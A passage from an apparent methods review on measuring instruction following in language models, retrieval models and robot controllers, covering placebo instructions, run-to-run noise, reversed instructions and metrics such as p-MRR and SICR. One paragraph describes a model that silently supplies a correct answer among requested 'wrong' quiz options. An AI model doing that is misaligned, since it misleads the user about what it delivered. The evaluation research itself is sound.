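Suzuki and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to associate these nouns with particular tasks, so the choice of noun affected the output even when the request meant the same thing. The smallest model lost only about one point on average. All three models are old and were trained on a limited set of instruction templates, so current models may be much less sensitive.

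A tester therefore can't assume that a placebo is harmless, or that one placebo represents all others. If an instruction does better than a damaging placebo, it may have no benefit of its own. The tester can notice this more easily by using several unrelated sentences as placebos and reporting each result as well as the average. Including a condition with no added text also helps.

### How much identical runs differ

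Even with every setting fixed, repeating a condition can change its score by more than many instructions would. Chen and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol three times on the same 54 simulated systems, with the same prompt, limits and grader. The grader accepted 43% of its answers in the first run, 22% in the second and 31% in the third.

A paired test of the first two runs gives p = 0.003. If someone had added an instruction before the second run, it would have seemed to halve the success rate. The researchers made 12 such comparisons between repeated runs, across three models and two measures of success. If nothing had changed between runs, the chance of at least one p-value this low would be at most about 4%. The difference may have been a coincidence, or something may have changed on the provider's servers without the researchers knowing.

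An unusual first run can also hide an effect. With its full history, GPT-6.1 Sol had 43% of its answers accepted, 11 points above its average over three ordinary runs. But its first run also had 43% accepted, so a comparison with that run alone shows no difference.

Adeniji and colleagues found a clear case of an effect that disappeared. They gave Nemotron 30 arithmetic problems and raised the limit on each reply from 1,024 tokens to 4,096, keeping the maximum at 50 steps. They then repeated the comparison with two more seeds:

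| Seed | Correct with 1,024 tokens | Correct with 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| First | 21 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Second | 27 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Third | 27 of 30 | 26 of 30 |

With the first seed, accuracy was 20 percentage points higher under the higher limit, but with the other two it was slightly lower. Over all three seeds the difference is about three points, which could easily be due to chance. The model had moved to a different group of servers before the later runs, so the seed may not be the only thing that changed. The server change would also be a difference in protocol, and an experimenter who ran the two limits on different days could have mistaken its effect for an effect of the limit.

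In the same study, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b attempted 432 questions twice under identical conditions at temperature zero, and its answer changed between right and wrong on 8% of them.

Token use also varies. Jiang and colleagues twice ran an unchanged Codex agent on 96 tasks, with three attempts at each task. Its success rate was nearly the same in both sets (52.4% and 52.8%), but it used 9% more tokens in the second. A tester who saw that increase after adding an instruction might wrongly attribute it to the instruction.

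A simple way to measure this noise is to run the uninstructed condition twice and compare the two sets of outputs as if one had been produced with the instruction. The difference should be close to zero. If it is often ten points, a ten-point difference with the instruction is only weak evidence that the instruction had an effect.

### A specification for the testing rule

The following plan would test whether the line about running the tests changes what the coding agent does.

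| Part of the plan | Specification |
|---|---|
| Conditions | The file without the line, with the line, with an unrelated line of similar length in the same place, and with a line that asks for a different check, such as a spelling check |
| Placebo wording | Three unrelated lines, each used in a third of the placebo runs |
| Capacity | One dated model version, with the same limits on tokens and turns, the same tools and files, and no memory from earlier runs |
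| Protocol | The same jobs, seeds, harness version, sampling settings, rule for ending a run and log-reading script |
| Order | All conditions in turn on each job, not one condition per day |
| Number of runs | 120 jobs with four runs per condition |
| Primary measure | Share of runs in which the log shows a test after the last code change and before the final report: the rate with the line minus the average rate with the unrelated lines |
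| Other measures | The instruction effect, the results for each placebo line, task success and tokens used |

The primary measure compares the line with placebos to test whether the agent responds to the request in the line. The instruction effect is the better measure for a developer who only wants to know whether deleting the line would change anything. If the two measures differ, some of the line's effect probably comes from adding any text. The spelling-check condition shows whether a request for any kind of check also makes the agent run the tests.

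The number of runs comes from Miller's formula for the smallest detectable effect. Suppose the variance between repeated runs of a job is 0.2 in each condition, and the variance of the true effect between jobs is 0.05. With 120 jobs and four runs each, the comparison would detect a difference of about ten points 80% of the time. With one run each, the difference would have to be about 17 points to be detected that often. The full plan requires 1,920 runs, which may be too expensive for long jobs. If only an effect of 30 points or more would matter, about 15 jobs with four runs each would be enough under the same assumptions, although the formula is less reliable with so few jobs.

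If the line makes the agent use more tokens, the tester can repeat the comparison under a tighter token limit. The tester should also choose that limit in advance, since they could otherwise try several and report the one with the most striking result.

Before the first comparison run, the tester should record the primary measure, the number of runs, the smallest difference that would matter and how to treat failed runs. A public registry is best, since it shows when each decision was made. Nabi and colleagues instead froze a dated protocol in their own archive and logged every later change. They needed several changes, partly because their original rule for setting budgets left seven of 11 trial tasks without enough tokens for a first attempt. They also discarded, without looking at the results, eight runs that had started under old settings.

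Their records let readers separate planned tests from unplanned findings. On a small first set of programs, announcing a tight budget seemed to raise the repair rate by 7.4 points. They treated this as a lead and ran a larger test on the 136 programs, where the announcement lowered the rate by 4.2 points compared with the placebo.

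## What does changing or reversing an instruction show that removing it cannot?

Suppose a prompt contains a film review and an instruction to say whether the review is positive or negative. If a tester removes the instruction, the model might continue the review, summarise it or ask what the user wants. The compliance rate would then be close to zero, so the instruction effect would be large. But the runs without the instruction aren't attempts at the task, so the comparison mostly confirms that a model can't do a task nobody has specified.

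The effect of removing an instruction is also hard to interpret when the input itself suggests what to do. In *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, Lim and Lim (2025) removed the instruction from multiple-choice questions in the MMLU exam. The instruction told models to pick the correct option and reply with only its label, and a reply counted only if it matched that label exactly. Across 17 models, removing the instruction lowered the average score by 5.7 points when the options had letters, 1.9 points when they had numbers and 10.8 points when they had Roman numerals. One open model, OLMo-2 32B, lost 36 points with letters and less than one point with numbers. The type of label can hardly have changed what the model knew, so it more likely gave its answers in a form that failed the exact match, such as a letter followed by an explanation.

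If removing an instruction changes the output, that shows only that the output depends on the text being there, even when the task is clear with and without the instruction. A placebo instruction helps because it keeps some text but drops the request. A reversed instruction is more informative because it specifies a different result for the same input, often in nearly the same words. A model that ignores the instruction will give the same answer to both versions. If extra text merely disturbs the model, there is no particular reason to expect the answer that the reversed version specifies.

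Reversing an instruction can also help show whether a model is following it or guessing. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) tested ChatGPT on tracking boxes and keys in a simulated environment, with rules that negated statements or swapped the meaning of true and false. A model that ignored the rule would get 0% of the states right, and one that guessed would get 50%. ChatGPT got 70% to 80%, so it was probably using the rule. On a stricter measure that scored whole steps, though, it usually got 10% to 20% right, compared with more than 20% under normal instructions.

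### Misleading prompts and altered training

In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) tested models on entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They wrote more than 30 prompt templates. Some described the task properly, some asked about something else, some put an irrelevant sentence, such as a remark about cooking bonito flakes, between the two sentences, and some contained only the two sentences.

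Most of the models first learned from a small number of labelled examples. They learned just as fast with irrelevant sentences as with a proper instruction, but generally did far worse with no added text. A test that only removed the instruction would therefore have suggested that they were using its meaning.

The model T0++, given no examples, scored 78% with a template about whether the first sentence justified the second. It scored the same with the template "Is that grammatically correct?" Every sentence was grammatical, so a model that answered this question would have said yes each time and scored 52.7%. T0++ seems to have judged entailment even when asked about grammar.

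Webson and Pavlick point out that accuracy can't measure understanding directly. A person might understand an instruction and still do equally well with or without it, because the task is too hard or because they choose to ignore it. Webson and Pavlick doubt that their models ignored the templates, since misleading and empty templates would then have worked as well as proper ones. But T0++ scored significantly higher on average with proper templates than with any other kind.

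Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, altered the instructions during training instead. They trained a small T5 model on 756 tasks, each with a written definition, and tested it on new tasks. In one version, they reduced the definitions of classification tasks to a list of permitted labels and deleted the definitions of the other tasks, which mostly required free-text answers. These models did almost as well as models trained and tested with the full definitions. Replacing the worked examples with incorrect ones also did little harm when each task had at most 50 training items.

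Much of the benefit of training came from learning the format of an answer. With one training item per task, the share of classification answers that were permitted labels rose from 27% to 97%. Accuracy rose from 13% to 43%, about the same as the 42.6% expected from choosing a permitted label at random. With 200 items per task, accuracy reached 52%, so the models did learn something beyond the format.

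Training on more varied instructions may have made the definitions matter more. Kung and Peng also tested Alpaca, a later model. Deleting the definitions lowered its score by 9.6 points on free-text tasks, but by only 3.4 points on classification tasks, where the list of labels remained. Because both losses come from removing the definitions, they don't show how much of each definition Alpaca used.

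### Instructions that oppose training habits

Newer models can often carry out requests that contradict their training, but the results vary widely. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei, Miao and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,012 such requests in English and Chinese, including writing code without comments, adding a set number of typing errors, and answering ten easy questions so that exactly five answers are correct. On the English requests for wrong answers, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 93.9% and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored zero.

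Reasoning before answering seems to help. On the same English requests, the version of Qwen3-235B that reasons first scored 58%, and the version that doesn't scored 22%. In Chinese the scores were 95% and 20%. These versions also differ in their training, but ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6 also did better on the whole benchmark with reasoning switched on.

A high score on ordinary constraints didn't guarantee a high score on *Inverse IFEval*. The non-reasoning Qwen3-235B ranked fifth on IFEval but 15th on *Inverse IFEval*, where the best overall English score in 2025 was o3's 75.7%. *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) lists 72.3% for GPT-5.2, 72.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 80.9% for Gemini 3 Flash. The highest of these is only a modest improvement on o3's score, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since.

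Some of these failures may come from a lack of skill. For example, a model has to keep count to get exactly five answers right. Running the same question with both an ordinary and a reversed instruction helps show whether the model could do the underlying task.

### The instruction-following failure rate

Farajidizaji and Raina used such pairs to study Qwen3.5 models. They asked for correct or incorrect options in multiple-choice questions, the true sentiment of a text or its opposite, and the answer to an arithmetic word problem or twice that answer.

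Their instruction-following failure rate is

failure rate = P(ŷᵣ = y | ŷₒ = y)

where y is the correct answer to the original question, ŷₒ is the model's answer under the ordinary instruction and ŷᵣ is its answer under the reversed one. Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 problems under the ordinary instruction. If it still gives the original answer to 18 of those 90 under the reversed instruction, its failure rate is 20%. The other ten problems don't count, because a model that doesn't know the correct answer could seem obedient just by getting it wrong.

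The table shows failure rates in percent, averaged over three wordings of each instruction. RACE-Middle tests reading comprehension, FinancialPhraseBank tests sentiment classification of financial news, and MAWPS and MultiArith contain arithmetic problems.

| Model size (parameters) | RACE-Middle | FinancialPhraseBank | MAWPS | MultiArith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 95.7 | 97.7 | 60.8 | 60.7 |
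| 2 billion | 98.0 | 94.1 | 24.2 | 21.5 |
| 4 billion | 80.7 | 32.5 | 25.2 | 19.9 |
| 9 billion | 25.1 | 57.3 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| 27 billion | 4.2 | 2.4 | 5.6 | 17.7 |

With the ordinary instruction, the smallest model answered 70% of the RACE-Middle questions correctly and the largest answered 95%, so even the smallest could do the task reasonably well.

At the middle sizes, the result depends heavily on the wording. The 9-billion-parameter model's average failure rate on financial news is 57.3%, with a standard deviation of 47.5 points across the three wordings of the instruction to give the opposite sentiment. With only three values between 0 and 100, a spread that wide means one wording had a failure rate of about 6% or less and another had one of about 85% or more. A researcher who tested only one wording could have concluded that this model almost always follows a reversed instruction,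 or that it rarely does.

MultiArith is an exception to the improvement with size. The largest model solved 97% of the problems under the ordinary instruction, compared with 78% for the 9-billion-parameter model, but was more likely than the smaller model to give the original answer when told to double it. This exception may not be general, because the dataset has only 180 problems and the largest model's failure rate varied by 8.8 points between wordings. The low failure rates of small models on MultiArith are even less reliable. The 2-billion-parameter model solved only about 11 of the 180 problems, so its failure rate of 21.5% comes from two or three problems per wording.

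The setup may also exaggerate the effect of size. Farajidizaji and Raina turned reasoning off and, on the multiple-choice and sentiment tasks, looked only at the scores for the model's first token. The model therefore had to work out the correct answer and then change it before writing anything. A larger model may be better at doing both at once, and a smaller one might do much better if it could write down the correct answer first.

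### Wrong answers that count as obedience

The failure rate counts only original answers as failures, so any other answer counts as following the instruction. If the correct answer is 12 and the model should return 24, an answer of 17 is still counted as a success.

This is a serious problem for models that make many arithmetic mistakes. The 2-billion-parameter model solved only 40% of the MAWPS problems under the ordinary instruction, so many of its apparently doubled answers may just be wrong. Its failure rate of 24% on MAWPS may therefore understate how often it disobeys, especially since it almost never followed the reversed instruction on RACE-Middle or financial news.

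In multiple choice, every answer except the correct one satisfies the reversed instruction, so each answer is scored correctly. But picking one of the four options at random would give a failure rate of 25%, almost exactly the 9-billion-parameter model's rate on RACE-Middle. That model may well be following the instruction on some questions and ignoring it on others, but the rate alone can't show this. The largest model's rate of 4.2% is much stronger evidence that it follows the instruction, because a model has to identify the correct option to avoid it so reliably.

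A better test would score the requested answer directly. Here are invented results for two models on 100 problems that both solve under the ordinary instruction:

| Answer when told to double | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Original answer | 20 | 20 |
| Twice the original answer | 75 | 25 |
| Another number | 5 | 50 |
| No number, or a refusal | 0 | 5 |

Both models have a failure rate of 20%, but model A gave the requested answer three times as often. To estimate the effect of reversing the instruction, the tester can subtract the rate at which the model gives the doubled answer under the ordinary instruction:

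reversal effect = P(ŷᵣ = 2y) − P(ŷₒ = 2y)

Both models solved all 100 problems, so the second term is zero and the effects are 75 and 25 points. The tester should leave out problems whose answer is zero, since doubling zero doesn't change it.

For multiple choice, the instruction could ask for the option after the correct one, with A following D. Only one option would then comply, so random picking would succeed 25% of the time, instead of 75% when any wrong option counts. Sentiment has only two labels, so random answers will match the requested one half the time. Counting a success only when the model gets both the ordinary and the reversed version right lowers that to 25%, and a model that ignores the instruction scores zero.

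Murthy, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Instruction-following Abilities of Language Models using Knowledge Tasks*, had already scored requested answers directly. They took questions from five existing benchmarks and added instructions such as to print the correct answer in capitals, spell it backwards, or increase it by one if it was a number. A response passed only if it matched the correct answer with the requested change made. GPT-4o chose the correct label 81% of the time, but its score averaged about 29 points lower with the added instructions. Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from 36% to about 3%.

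They also automatically sorted errors into knowledge errors and instruction-following errors. A model made a knowledge error if it applied the change correctly but to the wrong option, and an instruction-following error if it gave the right option unchanged. An answer could count as both, and about a fifth of the errors were neither.

Some of the instruction errors probably reflect a lack of skill, because spelling a phrase backwards can be hard for a model that works in tokens. To check this, researchers could give the model the correct answer and ask it only to make the change. If it still fails, its failure on the full question is weak evidence that it ignored the instruction.

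Murthy and colleagues also included cases where an instruction shouldn't change anything, such as "increase the answer by one if it is a number" when the answer is a word. Models of every size did worse in these cases. An instruction can therefore change the output even when its condition isn't met, and a test that only checks whether the output changed would count this as evidence that the model followed the instruction.

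### Tasks that need both the input and the instruction

Sentiment reversal works well as a test when the reviews and instructions are balanced:

| | Told to give the true sentiment | Told to give the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Positive review | positive | negative |
| Negative review | negative | positive |

A model that uses only the review and reports its true sentiment gets half of these cases right. A model that uses only the instruction also gets half right, because each instruction calls for "positive" half the time. Scoring much above 50% requires using both the review and the instruction. In Webson and Pavlick's experiment, by contrast, a model could often infer the usual task from the two sentences alone. For a rule such as "reply in capitals", a model can comply without understanding the question.

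*Tell Me What To Learn* (Bennett, Zollo and Zemel, 2026) used the same principle to test memory. Its system reads a document and stores a compressed version for answering later questions. An instruction given with the document specifies what to learn, such as only the facts in one category or only the formatting. The researchers assigned instructions to documents at random, so the document itself did not indicate what to remember.

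The documents contained deliberately false facts, such as Angola being in Antarctica. If the system later repeated one, it must have learned it from the document. For each document, the researchers asked about facts the system should have learned and facts it should have ignored. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. For facts the system should have ignored, the correct answer is the true one from before it read the document.

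| System | Facts to learn | Facts to ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12B, with documents and instructions in its prompt | 98.5 | 1.2 |
| Llama3-8B, with documents and instructions in its prompt | 76.4 | 22.0 |
| Llama3-8B, after training on this task | 79.1 | 51.5 |
| Instruction-controlled memory | 95.8 | 77.4 |

Gemma scored highest on the facts it should learn, but it also repeated nearly all the false facts it should have ignored. If the test had asked only about the facts to learn, Gemma would have ranked first at following the instruction, even though the instruction had almost no effect on which facts it learned.

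The categories in the test instructions had not appeared in training, so the memory system was not just repeating choices it had learned for particular categories. A version trained to read from memory but not to choose what to store lost nearly all of the improvement, which suggests that the instruction affected what the system stored, not only what it retrieved. The researchers trained the system specifically for this kind of selection, so the result shows that such control is possible, but not that ordinary assistants with memory have it.

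A second experiment, about user preferences, addresses the problem of random errors. After a conversation, the system had to choose one of four replies to a new request, one of which matched a preference it should have ignored. Bennett and colleagues compared this choice with the one the same system made without any memory of the conversation. The two choices differed in about 19% of cases for the memory system and about 18% for a trained model with the conversations in its prompt. If these changes were random, a third of them would be to the reply that matched the preference. The share was 33% for the memory system, so its changes look random. It was 60% for the other model, so the preference was still influencing its choices.

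Outside text generation, researchers can also change an instruction while keeping the input fixed. For example, a search instruction can reverse which documents are relevant, and a correction can tell a robot to do the opposite.

### Is it a failure to refuse a perverse instruction?

Users sometimes have good reasons to want a wrong answer, such as a teacher who needs plausible incorrect options for a quiz. But following an instruction to double a medicine dose after calculating it could hurt someone, so refusing would be better. A refusal counts as noncompliance in both cases, but whether it is a fault depends on the request.

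Refusals can also show that an instruction had an effect. If a model normally answers a question and objects only when told to answer it wrongly, the instruction has changed its behaviour, though not in the way the user wanted. The invented table therefore has a separate row for refusals. Farajidizaji and Raina's test would usually count a refusal to double an answer as obedience, because the refusal doesn't give the original number. Their multiple-choice test could not detect refusals, because the software always chose the highest-scoring of the four letters.

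Some benchmarks give models credit for objecting to a question. One type of question in *Inverse IFEval* has no correct option, and the model should say so. In one example, two workshops make 36 and 40 televisions a day, and the question asks how many they make together in 20 days. The answer is 1,520, but the options run from 1,516 to 1,519. In English, Claude 4 Opus scored 90% on requests for deliberately wrong answers but only 30% on these faulty questions. The open model GPT-OSS-120B showed the opposite pattern, scoring 33% and 66%. o3-mini scored 94% and 63%, so a high score on one type doesn't require a low score on the other.

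Objections can also make simpler tests harder to interpret. When Lim and Lim left the options blank and kept only their labels, models averaged 13.9% with letters, well below the 25% expected from guessing. A model that sensibly pointed out that the options were blank would have scored zero. Such objections probably don't explain most of the shortfall, because the same models averaged 23.3% when the options were still blank but labelled with numbers.

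Testers can avoid much of this ambiguity by choosing harmless reversals, such as doubling a number in a puzzle, and explaining why they want the changed answer. They should also distinguish open refusals from silent ones. If a model says it won't write incorrect options, the teacher can write them or use another model, but if it silently supplies a correct answer as one of the "wrong" options, the teacher may not notice until a student loses a mark for choosing it.

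## How is the effect measured when the output is a ranking?

A retrieval model selects the documents that a search system shows. It scores how well each document fits the query and sorts the documents by score. An embedding model turns the query and each document into lists of numbers and compares the lists. A reranker reads the query and the documents together, which is slower, so it usually sorts only the documents that a faster model has already found.

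Some retrieval models accept a query and an instruction about what counts as relevant. In an example from *FollowIR* (Weller, Chang and colleagues, 2024), the query is about how the Channel Tunnel has affected the British economy or way of life. Under the instruction, documents about changes in lifestyle are relevant, but documents about the tunnel's cost and construction schedule are not.

A standard relevance score like nDCG can be high even when the model ignores such an instruction. nDCG adds 1/log₂(rank + 1) for each relevant document and divides the sum by the total for the best possible order. Suppose a collection has five documents about the tunnel, four of them on British life and one on construction costs. A model that ignores the instruction puts all five at the top, with the irrelevant construction document third. Its nDCG over the first five results is still 0.96 out of 1, because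 the query alone is enough to find documents about the tunnel.

### How p-MRR works

Weller and colleagues wanted a score that depends on the instruction. They started with queries from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations whose organisers write detailed instructions for the people who judge the documents. Two annotators narrowed each instruction so that about half of the relevant documents stopped being relevant and no new ones became relevant. The benchmark has 104 queries, each with an original and a changed instruction. Both runs include an instruction, so the comparison is more like the reversals in the previous section than a test with and without an instruction.

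If a model follows the changed instruction, the documents that stopped being relevant should move down. The metric, p-MRR, compares their reciprocal ranks (1 divided by the rank) before and after. For a document that moves from rank R₁ to rank R₂, it is the fall in reciprocal rank divided by the larger of the two reciprocal ranks:

p-MRR = (1/R₁ − 1/R₂) ÷ max(1/R₁, 1/R₂)

The score simplifies to 1 − R₁/R₂ when the document falls and R₂/R₁ − 1 when it rises. A document that falls from rank 2 to rank 10 scores 1 − 2/10 = +0.8, and one that rises from 10 to 2 scores 2/10 − 1 = −0.8. A one-place move counts for more near the top, so falling from 1 to 2 scores +0.5, while falling from 99 to 100 scores +0.01. The software averages the scores within each query, then across queries, and researchers usually multiply the result by 100.

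The average can be zero because the model ignored the change and no document moved, or because it moved some documents the right way and others the wrong way. For example, a move from rank 2 to rank 10 exactly cancels a move from rank 10 to rank 2. A model that follows the instruction perfectly can also score zero on a document that was already below all the documents that are still relevant, because that document doesn't need to move.

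p-MRR can be positive even when the model hasn't followed the instruction, because the metric is calculated only from documents that stopped being relevant. For example, the longer instruction might have confused the model and pushed every document on the topic down. A tester can rule this out by checking that the documents that are still relevant kept their places.

Here are some of the results on *FollowIR*. The relevance score is for the original instructions.

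| Model | Relevance score | p-MRR |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 13.2 | −2.1 |
| E5-Mistral | 23.1 | −3.5 |
| OpenAI v3 Large | 25.3 | −2.7 |
| Google Gecko | 25.3 | +2.3 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 23.4 | +10.1 |
| FollowIR-7B | 24.8 | +12.2 |

BM25 is an old formula that scores documents by the words they share with the query. OpenAI's and Google's embedding models tied on relevance, but OpenAI's moved the documents slightly the wrong way. FollowIR-7B, a version of Mistral that the researchers trained on longer instructions, scored +12.2. That is still modest, about what a model would get if every affected document fell from rank 7 to rank 8.

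### Adding a run without the instruction

*Beyond Content Relevance* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) presents InfoSearch, a benchmark that runs each query without an instruction, with one, and with a reversed one. For the query "What helps for acne?", one instruction asks for information about progesterone, and its reversal asks for an answer that avoids the term. Other instructions concern the document's audience, format, language, length or source. The benchmark has 600 queries and 1,598 instructions. Each instruction has a reversal and one target document, which should move up the ranking with the instruction and down with the reversal.

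The first of the benchmark's two metrics, the strict instruction compliance ratio (SICR), is the share of instructions that improve both the target's rank and its relevance score, compared with the run without an instruction, and whose reversed versions make both worse.

The weighted instruction sensitivity evaluation (WISE) gives partial credit. Call the target's rank R₀ without an instruction, R₊ with it and R₋ with the reversal. The model earns a reward if R₊ ≤ R₀ < R₋ and otherwise gets zero or a penalty of up to −1. The reward is 1 if the target ends up first and started among the top N, where N is the number of documents that suit the plain query. For other targets that started in the top 20, it is

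(1 − √(R₀ − R₊)/20) ÷ √R₊

and for targets that started lower it is 0.01. The table applies the metrics to five invented cases with N = 3, assuming that relevance scores change in the same direction as ranks. The p-MRR column compares the instruction with its reversal.

| R₀ | R₊ | R₋ | p-MRR | Meets SICR | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 15 | +0.67 | yes | 0.40 |
| 100 | 50 | 150 | +0.67 | yes | 0.01 |
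| 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 | no | −0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | +0.88 | no | 1.00 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | no | 0 |

p-MRR is the same in the first two rows, although few users would notice a document moving from rank 100 to rank 50. WISE corrects this. In the third row, the model raised the document even though it was told to avoid it. WISE penalizes this, but p-MRR is zero, the same as in the last row, where the model did not react at all.

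The new metrics also have defects. Zhou and colleagues intended WISE to reward larger improvements more, but the printed formula rewards them less: a document that rises from rank 6 to rank 5 scores 0.42, and one that rises from rank 10 to rank 5 scores 0.40. SICR gives no credit for a target that is already first without the instruction, as in the fourth row. A model that always puts a suitable document first can therefore average at most about 61% on SICR.

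GPT-4o, the best of the 15 models on InfoSearch, had an SICR of 32.1% and a WISE score of 33.5 (the maximum is 100). Its SICR was 55.5% on language instructions, such as a request for an answer in Chinese, and 10.3% on length instructions. Its SICR on language instructions could not have been above 58.5%, because it already ranked a suitable document first for 83% of those queries without an instruction. The best embedding model, GritLM, had an average SICR of 6.9% and a WISE score of −11.1, and every other embedding model had a lower WISE score. These models are from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

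Instructor-XL, an older embedding model, scored 30.4 on p-MRR against GPT-4o's 15.0, although its SICR was only 2.7%. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the metric, but part of the problem may be how they applied it. In their example, a document that rises from rank 10 to rank 5 scores −0.5. That score is right if the document has stopped being relevant, but wrong if the instruction asks for it.

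Researchers still use p-MRR. Both *Dual-View Training for Instruction-Following Information Retrieval* (2026) and *GEM* (2026) report it as their measure of sensitivity to instructions.

### Better relevance without better instruction following

*mFollowIR* (Weller, Chang et al., 2025) repeats the original test with documents in Persian, Chinese and Russian. One query is for articles about health risks from Teflon, and the changed instruction adds the condition that the use of Teflon be related to chemicals. A model can find many suitable articles from the words "Teflon" and "health risk" and still miss the added condition.

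The best embedding model, a version of Promptriever, had an average nDCG of 0.52 and a p-MRR of +10.4 when queries and instructions were in English. When both were in the documents' language, its nDCG rose to 0.54 but its p-MRR fell to +5.2. Promptriever's training included many English instructions, which may explain why it followed instructions in other languages less well.

Training can also improve instruction following while leaving relevance almost unchanged. In *Towards Better Instruction Following Retrieval Models*, Zhuang, Trinh and colleagues (2025) built about 39,000 training examples, each with an instruction, a query and a suitable passage. For each one they added two mismatched examples, one with a subtly altered instruction and one with a subtly altered query. Training on this data raised the p-MRR of e5-base-v2, a small embedding model, from −3.9 to +5.1 on FollowIR. Its relevance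 score rose only from 16.1 to 16.5, so a standard relevance test would have shown almost none of the improvement.

*Can Instructed Retrieval Models Really Support Exploration?* (Maheshwari, Mysore and Zamani, January 2026) tested a kind of search in which a researcher starts from one paper and looks for others like it. The instruction specifies whether the papers should be similar in background, method or results. Experts had judged the candidates separately for each aspect, so a paper could be relevant for its method but not for its results. The table shows how GritLM performed with different instructions.

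| What GritLM received | nDCG | p-MRR |
|---|---|---|
| Short instruction naming the aspect | 42.4 | +2.0 |
| Generic instruction with no aspect | 42.1 | +0.2 |
| Detailed definition of the aspect | 41.4 | +2.0 |
| Paraphrases of the short instruction (average of three) | 42.0 | +1.5 |
| Short instruction, plus only the sentences about that aspect | 38.2 | +5.9 |

The specific instruction improved relevance by only 0.3 points over the generic one. GritLM scored about six points higher than SciNCL, a model that takes no instructions, but it kept nearly all of that advantage with the generic instruction, so the advantage came from GritLM being a better search model, not from its response to the named aspect.

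Cutting the starting paper down to the sentences about the aspect nearly tripled p-MRR but lowered relevance by four points, probably because the model lost useful context. The experts' judgements scored +25.3 on p-MRR, so a perfect 100 is not a realistic target. GritLM still scored far below the experts.

GritLM's results changed little when Maheshwari and colleagues paraphrased the instruction, but other models may be more sensitive. In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) tested six embedding models on 11 datasets and found that choosing the wording of the instructions could put any of the models in first place.

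### Can keyword overlap imitate instruction following?

A model that only matches words will appear to follow an instruction to find documents about progesterone, because the instruction and the relevant documents both contain the word. The instruction to avoid progesterone also contains it, so matching words can rank the same document higher under both instructions. On InfoSearch's keyword instructions, E5-Mistral had an nDCG of 79.5, slightly above GPT-4o's 78.8, but its SICR was zero, compared with 60.6% for GPT-4o.

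Weller and colleagues found more evidence of this on three standard search datasets. They tested ten models that had done poorly with long instructions, replacing their usual short instructions with keywords. Scores changed by only about a point for most of the models.

Overlap in meaning can cause a similar problem. In *Your Prompt Should Do More*, Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026) gave eight embedding models about 50 instructions, including irrelevant ones and the string "asdfjkl qpwoeiru zxcvbnm". Relevant instructions tended to score higher, but irrelevant ones were regularly among the best, and so was the random string for one of the strongest models.

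To make the instruction matter, the researchers then added a paraphrase of each question to the documents. A model told to retrieve the answer should ignore the paraphrase, even though it is closer in meaning to the question than the answer is. The small Qwen3 embedding model ranked the right passage first for 72% of questions without the paraphrases, but for only 1% with them. Adding unrelated questions instead lowered the score only to 69%, so the larger number of documents was not the main cause of the drop. After training on examples with such paraphrases, the model scored 47% with paraphrases present and 71% without.

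The most direct test of keyword overlap is SwitchIR, which Wu and Zhang (2026), in *When Direction Matters*, published in November 2026. Each item has one query, two documents and two opposite instructions, so the model has to change which document it ranks first. There are three kinds of item:

- The instructions name different attributes, such as teenage or adult users.
- The instructions use the same words but swap what to include and exclude, such as pricing information and safety warnings.
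- The instructions reverse a relation, such as "A causes B" and "B causes A".

The table shows the percentage of items on which a model chose correctly under both instructions. For the second and third kinds, the model also had to choose correctly with two versions of each instruction.

| Model | Different attribute | Include and exclude swapped | Relation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 25 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
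| BM25 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Promptriever | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| GritLM | 100 | 96 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3 reranker, 4 billion parameters | 100 | 100 | 29.2 |

BM25, which ranks documents by keyword overlap, got every item right when one word distinguished the documents, and none when the documents used the same words. So matching keywords can produce a perfect score on some items without following the instruction. BM25's success also depended on the artificial wording of the items. On a smaller set with more natural passages, it scored zero on all three kinds of items.

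The neural models handled swapped inclusions and exclusions well, so they did more than match words. But Promptriever never passed a reversed-relation item, even though its FollowIR p-MRR of 12.8 was the highest of the six embedding models that Wu and Zhang compared. A high p-MRR therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can follow an instruction whose meaning depends on who did what to whom.

Wu and Zhang also explain why embedding models fail on these items. Let b be the score advantage the model gives one of the two documents regardless of the instruction, and r the amount by which the instruction shifts the scores in the right direction. The correct document's lead is r + b under one instruction and r − b under the other, so the model gets both right only if r exceeds the absolute value of b. If b is 0.03 and r is 0.01, the leads are 0.04 and −0.02. The instruction has shifted the scores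 correctly, but the same document ranks first both times, so a rank-based metric would show no effect.

In the four embedding models analysed, the most common result was a shift in the right direction that was too small. On the more natural items, this happened in 46% to 59% of cases, and the shift was large enough in only 14% to 33%.

Training helped the larger models most. Wu and Zhang trained Qwen3 embedding models on five types of relation and tested them on a sixth. On the natural items, the 4-billion-parameter model improved from 10% to 70%, and the 0.6-billion-parameter model from 2% to 14%.

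## Do robots act on the instruction or on the scene?

A vision-language-action model controls a robot. It takes the current camera image and a written instruction, such as "put the carrot on the plate", and predicts a short series of movements, each specifying how far to shift and turn the gripper and whether to open or close it. The robot carries out some of these movements, and the model then receives a new image. Many of these models are language models that developers have trained further on recordings of robot arms. OpenVLA, for example, divides each dimension of movement into 256 intervals and outputs the chosen interval as a token.

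Each recording usually comes with one instruction. If a scene with a soup can in a certain place always came with the instruction to pick up the soup, a model can learn to pick up the soup whenever it sees that scene. Using the instruction would not improve its predictions, so training does little to make the model use it. Its success in that scene would then be coincidental compliance.

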